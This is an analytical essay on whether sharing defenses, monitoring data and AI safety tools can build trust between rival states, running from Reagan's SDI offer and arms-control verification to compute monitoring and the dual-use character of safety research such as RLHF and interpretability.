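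In February 1987, four months after Reykjavik, Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, was still working on a plan for sharing defenses. His *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)* outlined a system of sensors and interceptors in space under an international body, which could fire test missiles to check that nobody had rigged the system. The main difficulty he identified was that the Soviets would believe the offer only if they could be sure the system would protect them, and for that they would probably need access to its software and controls. They could then use what they learned to defeat it.

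Even under this scheme, defenses based mainly on the ground would have stayed under national control, so Soviet planners would have had to worry that the United States could keep a private shield behind the shared one.

Some American officials did not think Moscow needed reassurance. Fred Ikle, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* in June 1986 that the Soviets knew the United States could not deploy a shield for many years and that attacking the ground from space would be absurdly expensive. He believed they were claiming to be afraid to slow SDI down while they prepared their own defenses.

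Ikle had a point about Soviet activity. According to Podvig, in July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs on missile defense and anti-satellite weapons, intended to make a multilayered defense possible by 1995 if it proved necessary. Gorbachev told Reagan at Reykjavik that the Soviet Union would not proceed with strategic defense itself. This was narrowly true, since nobody had decided to deploy the new systems, but it left out the extensive research. Podvig also found that many of the projects predated SDI and that the defense industry used the American program to win support for them, so the projects are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders feared.

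Washington also saw sharing as a way to protect the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The day after Reagan set out his plan, Secretary of State George Shultz told him that the key aim was "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations, according to a White House aide's account in the Office of the Historian's note. Reagan thought a treaty based on his plan would do that. A government seeking superiority would also have wanted such a treaty, because it protected the program.

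Weinberger resented the Soviet response to the offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he recalled at a later meeting that the United States had offered ten years without deployment "plus sharing, and were scorned." The Soviets had never believed the offer, but he took their response as proof of bad faith.

By October 30, 1986, Gorbachev had softened his position and was ready to let the Americans test SDI in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. But nothing suggests that he had come to believe the offer to share. His scientists had already told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a shield cheaply, so he could compromise without trusting Reagan more.

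### Concessions that did change minds

Kydd's model explains how peaceful states might reassure each other through small first steps. He argues that Gorbachev's own concessions persuaded the West that Soviet aims had changed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to the United States' 846. In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people without asking for anything in return. He would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire, which an army needs mainly when advancing.

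These steps differed from Reagan's offer in several ways at once. A Soviet halt to nuclear testing, which began in August 1985, is a useful fourth case because it was visible but easy to reverse:

| Step | Cost when made | Could the other side check it? | How easily could the sender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to share SDI | Almost none | Not until a system existed | Easily, by not delivering |
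| Halt to nuclear tests | Disputed | Mostly | Easily, by testing again |
| INF Treaty | More than twice as many missiles as the other side | Yes, through inspections on site | Slowly, by building new missiles |
| 1988 troop cuts | Much of the force for a surprise attack | Yes, as the units left | With difficulty, by sending them back |

The Soviet testing halt suggests that a visible concession was not enough to convince the United States of peaceful intent. Poindexter accepted that the Soviets had apparently stopped testing, but Reagan told Gorbachev at Reykjavik that they had largely finished modernizing their weapons first. He added that Moscow had secretly prepared for a huge series of tests during an earlier moratorium and then broken it. The halt seemed to Reagan to require little sacrifice and to be easy to reverse, so this case can't show which concern mattered more.

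Gorbachev's offer of deep arms cuts at Reykjavik did not convince the Americans, who distrusted Soviet promises much as he distrusted Reagan's. In January 1987, Robert Gates, the acting head of the CIA, warned that the Soviets would be better placed than most people realized in a world without ballistic missiles. Wilson interprets this as a warning that Gorbachev might be laying a trap.

The INF Treaty and the troop cuts both involved sacrifice, were visible and were hard to reverse, so we can't tell from them how much each feature contributed. The kind of sacrifice probably mattered most, because a Soviet government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks and river-crossing units far more than a peaceful one. Reagan's offer would have passed the same test only if he had handed over a working shield. That would have given Moscow something it probably could not build,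 since the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* found that the Soviets had little confidence in their ability to compete in space-based defenses over the next decade.

It is also hard to prove that these concessions changed American beliefs. The clearest sign came in Moscow in May 1988, after the INF Treaty but before the troop cuts, when Reagan took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire," saying he had been talking about "another time, another era." This was also a diplomatic gesture, since the historians Hunt and Reynolds report that Gorbachev had privately urged him in March to say something of the kind. The next administration was more cautious and spent its first months in 1989 reviewing policy toward Moscow, even though Gorbachev had already announced the withdrawals.

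Personal contact may explain part of the change. Gorbachev's interpreter, Pavel Palazchenko, told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that he saw the chemistry and trust between the two leaders change at Reykjavik, more than a year before they signed the INF Treaty. Soviet reforms and the release of dissidents gave Americans other reasons to reconsider.

Economic pressure is harder to reconcile with Kydd's argument. Ikle thought that economic problems were forcing Gorbachev to choose his military spending carefully. If the Soviet Union cut its forces because it could no longer afford them, an aggressive government might have done the same. However, Zubok suggests in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev felt a moral repugnance toward nuclear weapons and had little interest in the technical details. He may have had both motives, and Western observers could not easily tell them apart. But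 they could count the tanks near the border, and having fewer there made the Soviet Union less dangerous whatever its motives.

### NATO and Russia after 2010

At its Lisbon summit in November 2010, NATO decided to build a missile defense for its European members and invited Russia to cooperate. President Dmitry Medvedev proposed a joint system in which Russia and NATO would each be responsible for stopping missiles crossing its own sector. NATO refused to rely on Russia for its members' defense and preferred two separate systems that would exchange data through joint centers.

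Russia then demanded a legally binding guarantee that NATO would not use the shield against Russian missiles, with agreed, verifiable limits on the interceptors. The United States instead offered a political assurance and invited Russia to observe an interceptor test with Russian sensors. The test could have shown how fast that interceptor flew, but not how many the United States would build later or how fast newer models would be, which was why Russia wanted limits.

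In March 2013, the United States canceled the last phase of its European missile defense plan, which included the faster interceptor that worried Russia most. This reduced what the shield might do, but Washington presented it as a way to pay for defenses against North Korea. Russian officials said it was not a concession and kept asking for guarantees. Their reaction fits the theory fairly well, because a government that cancels a weapon for its own reasons gives little evidence of its attitude toward a rival, and the United States could still revive the project.

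That October, President Vladimir Putin dissolved the Russian working group on missile defense cooperation with NATO. NATO formally ended the talks in April 2014, when it suspended all practical cooperation after Russia annexed Crimea, but they had already failed by then.

### A briefing for China

In 2016, the United States and South Korea discussed deploying THAAD, an American system that intercepts shorter-range missiles as they come down, to protect South Korea from North Korea. China was mainly concerned about the system's radar, which can either guide THAAD's own interceptors or, in another mode, search much farther away for missiles that have just taken off. China feared that the radar's range would reach into its territory and that the radar could help other American defenses track Chinese missiles aimed at the United States.

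That spring, American officials offered to brief China on the system's technical limits. China did not accept the offer and demanded that the two allies abandon the deployment. Even if its fears about the radar were exaggerated, China's position was reasonable in one respect, because a briefing could have explained what the radar did in each mode but could not have prevented the United States from switching modes later.

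The United States and South Korea announced the THAAD deployment in July 2016 and installed the first equipment in 2017. China retaliated against South Korea with economic measures, such as closing many stores owned by Lotte, which had provided the land. In October 2017, Seoul and Beijing agreed to repair relations, and South Korea's foreign minister said the government was not considering more THAAD batteries and would not join an American regional missile defense network. These assurances addressed what China wanted much more directly than a technical briefing did. But they came from South Korea, so they revealed little about American intentions.

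### Golden Dome

In 2010 and 2016, the United States argued that its missile defenses were meant to stop missiles from Iran or North Korea, not Russia or China. President Donald Trump abandoned that argument in his January 2025 order for the program now called Golden Dome. The order called for interceptors in space and for defending the United States against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." A technical briefing could hardly reassure Russia or China about a system whose stated aims include stopping their missiles, unless it convinced them that the system would not work.

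In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called the plan deeply destabilizing. They objected that it rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons, a link Gorbachev had argued for at Reykjavik. Later that month, Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be working by the end of his term. China's foreign ministry then warned that the system could turn space into a battlefield and urged him to drop it. The Kremlin was milder at that point. It called the shield a sovereign matter for the United States but said it would require talks on strategic stability.

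Trump discussed sharing the system with Canada, an ally. He said that Canada wanted to join, and he later put the price of joining at $61 billion. He did not offer to share the system with Moscow or Beijing, though he told reporters that he would talk to Putin about it at the right time.

In September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the limits in New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired. He also warned that Russia would watch American plans for missile defense, particularly interceptors in space, and respond if they upset the balance. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the United States is now pursuing a national shield without agreed limits on the Russian missiles it would have to stop.

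## Does sharing monitoring and early-warning data build confidence?

Radar tracks, satellite images and sensor readings can show what a state is doing now, for example that no army is crossing a border, that nobody has launched a missile, or that a country is keeping to an agreed limit. They can't show what a government will do next year, because it may not have decided yet and much of the preparation for an attack takes place indoors.

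The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, which Reagan brought up at Reykjavik, illustrates this limit. The Soviet Union stopped testing while it negotiated a permanent ban with the United States and Britain, and anyone watching its test sites would have correctly concluded that it was not setting off bombs. At the end of August 1961, it began its largest series of tests up to that time. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that the Soviets had obviously been preparing the series for some time. An American panel concluded that they had done much of the research during the pause.

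Data about what a rival is doing now can still protect a state that distrusts it, as long as the data reveal preparations for an attack early enough for the state to respond.

### Sensors in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel went to war in October 1973, partly in the Sinai desert. In an agreement of September 1975, Israel gave up the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route across the Sinai for large mechanized forces, in return for monitoring by outsiders. The United Nations provided 4,000 peacekeepers. The United States built a sensor system around the passes and ran it from February 1976 to January 1980. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) reports that the system covered 620 square kilometers and cost $92.7 million.

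The sensors picked up vibration, sound, metal and heat, and American operators in nearby watch stations worked out what had set them off. If the cause was a violation, the Americans sent the same unencrypted report to both governments and to the UN, sometimes within five minutes. The sensors went off about 200 times a day, nearly always because of something harmless, such as a UN vehicle or a grazing camel. In four years the Americans reported only 90 violations, all minor. They attributed 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt, and could not identify the violator in the rest. Israel's count was higher partly because the sensors were close to Israeli lines.

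The system probably prevented some dangerous mistakes. In the early days, Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, and the Americans quickly explained the noise.

It is much less clear that the data changed either side's beliefs about the other's intentions. In May 1978, more than two years after the sensors came on, Israel's president, Ephraim Katzir, asked the Finnish general Ensio Siilasvuo, "can we trust the Egyptians?" Siilasvuo, who had commanded the UN force, replied that he would not trust anybody. He advised Israel to build economic ties that would give Egypt a reason to keep the agreement. Katzir could learn from the sensors that there were no Egyptian tanks in the passes, but he was asking what Egypt would do in the future.

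Israeli officials also drew different conclusions from the same facts. At one point Egypt had twice as many battalions in the Sinai as the agreement allowed. JTA's *Egyptian Violations of Sinai Accord Viewed As Technical Ones* reports that Defense Ministry sources considered this a technical violation and believed Egypt still wanted to abide by the agreement, while political sources took it more seriously.

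Vannoni argues that confidence from the American and UN monitoring contributed greatly to the Camp David agreement of September 1978 and the peace treaty of March 1979. This is plausible, but the effect of the monitoring is hard to separate from other causes. President Carter mediated in person for 13 days, and Egypt stood to recover the whole of the Sinai. Siilasvuo thought that the American sensors had added very little security. Congress's auditors found in 1977 that the surveillance mattered less than having Americans there at all, so American involvement itself may have reassured the two sides. Egypt's consent to the sensors was also weak evidence of peaceful intent, because Egypt would have wanted Israel out of the passes even if it had been planning another war.

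### Open Skies

Members of the Open Skies Treaty let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their entire territories. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed it in March 1992, and it took effect in January 2002. *The Open Skies Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) counts 1,500 flights under the treaty and 34 members before the United States withdrew.

When the United States signed the Open Skies Treaty, most analysts expected it to learn little new from the observation flights, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). If satellites can already photograph a country's bases, even an aggressive government loses little by letting a plane photograph them. Allowing the flights was therefore poor evidence of peaceful intent, but restricting them looked suspicious. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania,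 and along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by limiting flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases to Russian crews.

In May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. He said Russia appeared to be using photographs taken under the treaty to help it target infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Christopher Ford, one of his officials, conceded that this was "not a violation per se" but called it deeply corrosive to trust, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty* and a later report by the association. NATO disputed the targeting claim, Air & Space Forces Magazine noted, and many European allies still valued the treaty.

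After the United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020, Russia worried that American allies would pass photographs of Russia to Washington. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how Moscow demanded legally binding promises that the allies would not do this and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum. Russia left on December 18, 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine. The 32 remaining members could no longer fly over Russia, which together with Belarus had accounted for almost a third of all flights.

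Both governments ended up complaining about what the other could do with the photographs. Neither government's reasons for leaving suggest that years of flights had made it trust the other more. The flights may still have been useful to countries with few satellites of their own, which needed to know where Russian forces were regardless of what they thought Russia intended.

### The warning center that never opened

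A country might launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believes that it is under attack. To reduce this danger, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in September 1998 that the United States and Russia would share data on missile launches. The two countries ran a temporary joint center when the year 2000 arrived, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the center's purpose as limiting the consequences of a false warning and preventing a launch in response to one.

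The center never opened. About three years after the first announcement, a Pentagon official explained that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work, Fox News reported. The dispute suggests that neither side considered the center urgent, not that either was planning an attack.

Even a working center might not have revealed much about intent. Suppose Russian radar wrongly shows incoming American missiles, and the American officers at the center report that the United States has launched nothing. Their government would tell them to report the same thing if the attack were real. Russia could rely on the report only if the data were hard to fake or agreed with its own satellites. American data about a launch by a third country would be easier to believe, because the United States would usually have less reason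 to lie about it. An aggressive government would also have reason to take part in the center, as with nuclear locks.

### Three inspections or seven?

Negotiators tried between 1958 and 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because an explosion shakes the ground much like an earthquake. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy.

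Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. In Richards and Zavales's account, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections and Kennedy wanted eight to ten, while three and seven were the numbers of unmanned seismic stations under discussion. The two accounts are compatible if Washington later reduced its demand. Daley argues that seismology could not settle the right number of inspections, because each government was making a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

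Telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes turned out to be much easier than American officials had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The true figure was about zero. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963. But governments didn't agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, after more than 1,500 underground tests.

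Scientists did much of the preparation for that treaty before governments were ready to sign it. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 to study how countries could detect tests together, according to *GSETT 3* (1994), an outline of the group's third worldwide trial. The group spent two decades designing a network, exchanging seismic data and testing the results. The 1996 treaty provided for 170 seismic stations, 50 that send data continuously and 120 that send it on request.

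This work changed beliefs about what instruments could detect, which made it harder to dismiss a test ban as impossible to verify. There is little sign that it changed beliefs about intentions, and recordings of earthquakes could hardly show whether a government wanted to test again. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging more detailed seismic data, but Gorbachev's broader interest in arms control explains the proposal at least as well as the group's work does.

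### When proof is dangerous to give

Soviet fear of inspectors illustrates what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They point out that weapons programs, unlike a government's resolve, are not inherently hard to observe. A state could prove it was keeping an agreement by letting its rival look everywhere. On this account, good monitoring makes intent matter less without revealing it, because a rival that would catch any cheating at once doesn't need to trust the state or know whether the state is aggressive.

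The trouble is that inspectors also see other things. Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might secretly build weapons while the other monitors it. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the monitoring state won't exploit what it learns. If we ignore the small difference between this year's gains and next year's, monitoring deters cheating when

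chance that the program succeeds or inspectors catch it × value of the agreement ≥ (chance that it succeeds × gain from success) − cost of the program

Suppose a secret program has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, success would be worth 100, a year's work costs 2, and the agreement is worth 20 to the state that might cheat. A year of cheating then has an expected gain of 8, so deterring it requires at least a 40% chance that the state will lose the agreement. Success would expose the program, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Inspectors must supply the other 30 from the 90% of cases in which the program has not yet succeeded, so they need about a one-in-three chance of catching it in those cases.

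If the rival's satellites already provide that chance, the two sides can agree without inspections. Otherwise, inspections have to raise it to the required level. But suppose any inspections that raised the chance above 25% would also show the rival how to win a war easily. The inspected state would refuse to go above 25%, the rival would insist on 33%, and they couldn't agree on any level of access.

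Coe and Vaynman's historical cases mostly fit this pattern:

| Weapons | Could rivals check without inspections? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, since shipyards took years to build them, usually in the open | No inspections needed | Treaties |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No | Yes, including how low Britain's stocks were | No agreement |
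| Iraq's weapons programs, 1990–2003 | No | Yes, including how Saddam Hussein protected himself | No agreement, then war |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes, if inspectors could go anywhere at any time | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, after negotiators narrowed the inspections | INF Treaty |

The missile talks are the most persuasive case, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspections changed. But Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds, so the new procedures may not fully explain the outcome.

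Iraq shows how easily a rival can misread a refusal. Saddam obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even if he had no weapons to hide. Senior American officials took his refusal as evidence that he was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. With complete access, inspectors would have shown that Iraq had no such weapons, which might have prevented the war, but they could easily have missed the plan to restart the programs.

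Critics' most serious objection to the theory is that many agreements fail because at least one side doesn't want them, and that disputes over inspections are a symptom or an excuse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that verification matters only once both sides are open to an agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments also use negotiations to gain an advantage.

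Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, so there should be some bargain it prefers to an arms race. They also argue that domestic opponents can block agreements only because the available monitoring isn't good enough to satisfy them. The first reply works if both sides agree on who would win the race, and in the model each side does know the other's costs and prospects. But if each side expects to win, there may be no bargain that both prefer to racing.

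The history is mixed too. The warship treaties were easy to monitor, but Germany and Japan abandoned them after political changes at home. Seismologists could monitor underground tests to the 1963 standard decades before governments banned them. In her 2026 book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. The danger of exposing secrets seems to explain what kind of monitoring states accept better than whether they want an agreement.

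### Monitoring AI computing power

Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain amount of computation in advance and allow monitoring of it. Neither would have to stop training models, but each would get some warning of what the other was building.

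To check that a training run was below the threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips a data center had, how they were connected, how busy they were, what traffic passed between them, and something about the training itself. The monitor could also learn how quickly the country could assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did national security work, and how a leading AI company organized its most valuable process. Even simple summaries, collected over time, might reveal the pace of a company's experiments.

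Better analysis would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them deduce secrets from harmless-looking data, including old data they had kept. Suppose inspectors need electricity readings from 60 data centers, and the inspected country thinks it can safely release readings from 70. Better software reduces the number inspectors need to 50. But it also lets them infer so much more from each reading that the country now thinks it can safely release only 40, and the two sides can no longer agree.

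Daley expects politics to make this worse. When a country releases less data, it leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Doubts about cheating played a similar role in the test-ban talks. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its seismic signal 300 times weaker. A government panel put the likely reduction in apparent size at about tenfold. The method could work but was difficult to carry out, and opponents of a ban could assume the worst case.

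This cycle is a prediction, and seismology suggests that it isn't inevitable. Better instruments eventually let countries detect each other's bomb tests from abroad, which reduced the need for inspectors. Seismic waves carry some information about a bomb's size but almost none about the factory that made it. Data center records reveal much more about their owner, so Daley's worry is reasonable for AI. He suggests designing systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else, but considers this approach unproven against a determined government.

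Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. More efficient training methods could produce a dangerous model below the computing threshold, and some models gain abilities by using more computation after training. A monitor's warning would also come too late if it detected a forbidden training run only after someone had copied the finished model.

Even perfect monitoring would show only that a large training run was under way, not what the government meant to do with the model. But Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have little reason to give its rival warning. If the leading country agreed to be monitored, its rival could therefore infer that the leader was probably not counting on such a lead, though perhaps only because it did not think one was possible.

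## Which AI safety tools could a rival turn to other uses?

A developer that gives a rival a tool for making AI safer may also help it build more capable models, censor its citizens or trust AI with weapons. The likelihood depends on the tool. Training methods shape how a model behaves, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Robustness tools keep a model working properly when someone tries to trick it, and monitoring tools check for bad behavior while it is in use. Verification methods let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model, such as how much computing power went into training it.

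### Training that makes models safer and more useful

The standard example of a dual-use safety method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether using this method to make models more helpful and less harmful would also make them less capable. It did for small models. But the two largest models did better than before on general tests that gave no worked examples, and about as well as before on tests that gave some. The training also improved the programming skills of models that had already learned to code.

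*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, cites RLHF as an example of a capability externality, a gain in general performance that is a by-product of safety work. A rival that learned the method in 2022 would have made its product more capable as well as safer.

The models' improvement in programming probably came mostly from the helpfulness training, since Bai and colleagues thought the models had improved by getting better at following instructions in general. A sender worried about improving a rival's capabilities could therefore share only its harmlessness data. Anthropic at first did the opposite, publishing its helpfulness data and promising to release the harmlessness data later.

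RLHF can also instill whatever values the people running it choose. RAND points out that it works as well for Chinese Communist Party ideology as for freedom and equality. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same is true in general of alignment methods, which are meant to make AI act as people intend. A company can use the same technique to train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions or historical facts. They cite a report that China's internet regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. As an American example, they cite Elon Musk's announcement that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his chatbot, Grok.

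Censorship in the receiver's country doesn't make the sender easier to attack, so it is more a moral objection to sharing than a military one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a danger that could cross borders. Techniques that give people fine control over AI may make it less likely to escape human control, but may also help malicious people use it to cause a catastrophe. The paper suggests that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk, and that researchers look for safety methods that don't provide such fine control.

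### How interpretability led to more efficient models

RAND warns that interpretability discoveries have occasionally inspired more efficient AI designs. These designs help developers with few advanced chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls, but are no safer than other designs.

One of these discoveries concerned attention, which most language models use to compare each word with the words before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes small parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. If "Ms. Okafor" has appeared once in a text, such a part helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms." Redwood Research, a group that studies how language models work, found these parts in its own small models. Its researchers replaced one with a simple rule for matching and copying, and recovered about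 65% of the performance that the model lost without that part.

Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why designs that needed less computation produced worse text. They turned the copying behavior into a test in which a model had to recall the symbol that had followed a marker. Attention scored 100%, while two of the more efficient designs scored 36% and 7%. The researchers learned from this what those designs lacked, so they built a new one that also scored 100%. Models that combined it with a little attention generated text 2.4 times as fast as standard models.

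In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) added harder tests of the same kind and used them to design a model without attention. It matched the quality of a standard model with 20% less computing power for training. If that saving held for the largest models, 80 chips could do the work of 100, but the comparison used very small language models, with 335 million parameters.

A more recent example comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used interpretability methods to find which parts of a model's attention mattered for retrieving facts from long texts. They kept full attention only for those parts and replaced the rest with a substitute that needs less computation. Their model handled long texts as well as a more conventional mixed design that used twice as much full attention. The paper cites interpretability research from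 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Western research on understanding models has probably helped a Chinese company make its models cheaper to run.

Interpretability was only one contributor in each case. Fu and colleagues also drew on earlier work on forms of attention that need less compute, and much of the speed they achieved came from the type of design they started with. A rival that receives an interpretability finding still has to do most of the engineering. But these uses are hard for a sender to foresee. An official looking for military or commercial value in the work on copying would probably have found none.

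Knowing how safeguards work can also help someone weaken them, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this among the risks of interpretability tools.

### What a test can give away

A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs difficult questions and correct answers, so it contains some of the knowledge of the experts who write it. Sharing the test may reveal which routes to a weapon a government understands and which it considers most dangerous. Tests of cyberattacks can raise the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating the threat to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which the country would not want a rival to have.

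Testers also use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, so that they don't underestimate its dangerous abilities. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step." This improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A rival that learns a new technique like this can use it to improve its own models.

Finally, a developer that wants a model to be good at cyberattacks can use the test to see which versions are improving. RAND adds that the developer could use the test to train the model.

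These problems mostly concern tests of dangerous abilities. Bucknall and colleagues see much less risk in sharing tests for false or biased answers, or general software for running tests. Britain's AI Safety Institute has built one such program, Inspect, and a foundation in Singapore has built another, Moonshot. An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a trial. A sender can share the software but withhold its most sensitive test questions, although the receiver then has to trust the sender's account of the results on those questions.

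### Better brakes and faster driving

Robustness and monitoring tools make AI more reliable, and therefore more suitable for weapons. RAND compares them to seatbelts and brakes that encourage people to drive faster. American officials similarly feared that nuclear locks, by giving Pakistan better control over its weapons, would lead it to keep them closer to launch and raise the overall risk.

A safer tool can lead to more accidents if people use it much more often. Suppose an army's AI system for choosing targets makes a serious mistake once in 100 uses. Commanders don't trust it, so they use it only 200 times a year, and it makes two serious mistakes. A monitoring tool from a rival then cuts the rate to one in 2,000. The commanders now use the system 20,000 times a year, and it makes ten. The rival that shared the tool also faces a more effective army.

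If the army had been going to use the system 20,000 times anyway, the tool would instead have cut the number of mistakes from 200 to ten. A sender therefore needs to know whether the receiver is limiting its use of AI because the AI is unreliable. A tool that fixes this may remove a cautious receiver's reason for restraint, but it probably makes everyone safer if the receiver is reckless.

### Which research is safest to share?

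Bucknall and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of these risks. Their ratings of four research areas separate advancing AI worldwide from helping a rival catch up. A leading country may worry most about helping its rival catch up, even if the research hardly moves the world's best models forward:

| Area of research | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
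|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing power and testing software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tests of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

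Protocols are the safest to share because they contain what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting models from theft, without revealing their own security measures. The main danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes push for standards that favor their own industries.

Verification methods are relatively safe to share because they check claims instead of discovering something new. If a developer says it trained a model on certain data, the method only has to check whether that is true. A test, by contrast, might uncover an ability that nobody knew the model had. One side could still plant a flaw in a jointly built verification method and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

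They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed only approved sensors. But even limited access can reveal a great deal, as the American complaints about that treaty and Daley's worries about data center records illustrate. Research on verification may well be as safe as the table suggests, but using the methods on a rival's data centers is riskier.

The ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers, not measurements, and they apply to cooperation in which both sides contribute. There are no separate ratings for interpretability or training methods, which have the clearest history of improving AI models. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that rivals should avoid the riskier areas altogether.

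### Does safety rise with capability?

Researchers have tried to measure how closely safety and capability go together. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of several dozen language models a capability score based on 12 general tests. They then calculated how closely that score tracked the model's results on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always did better on the safety test, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that they always did worse. Their figures for chat models included:

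| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing what is ethical | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to get around safeguards, or "jailbreaks" (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
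| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 to −0.81 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half of the safety tests it covered largely tracked general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A rival that judges a company's intent by its improving safety scores may only be seeing the company's models become more capable.

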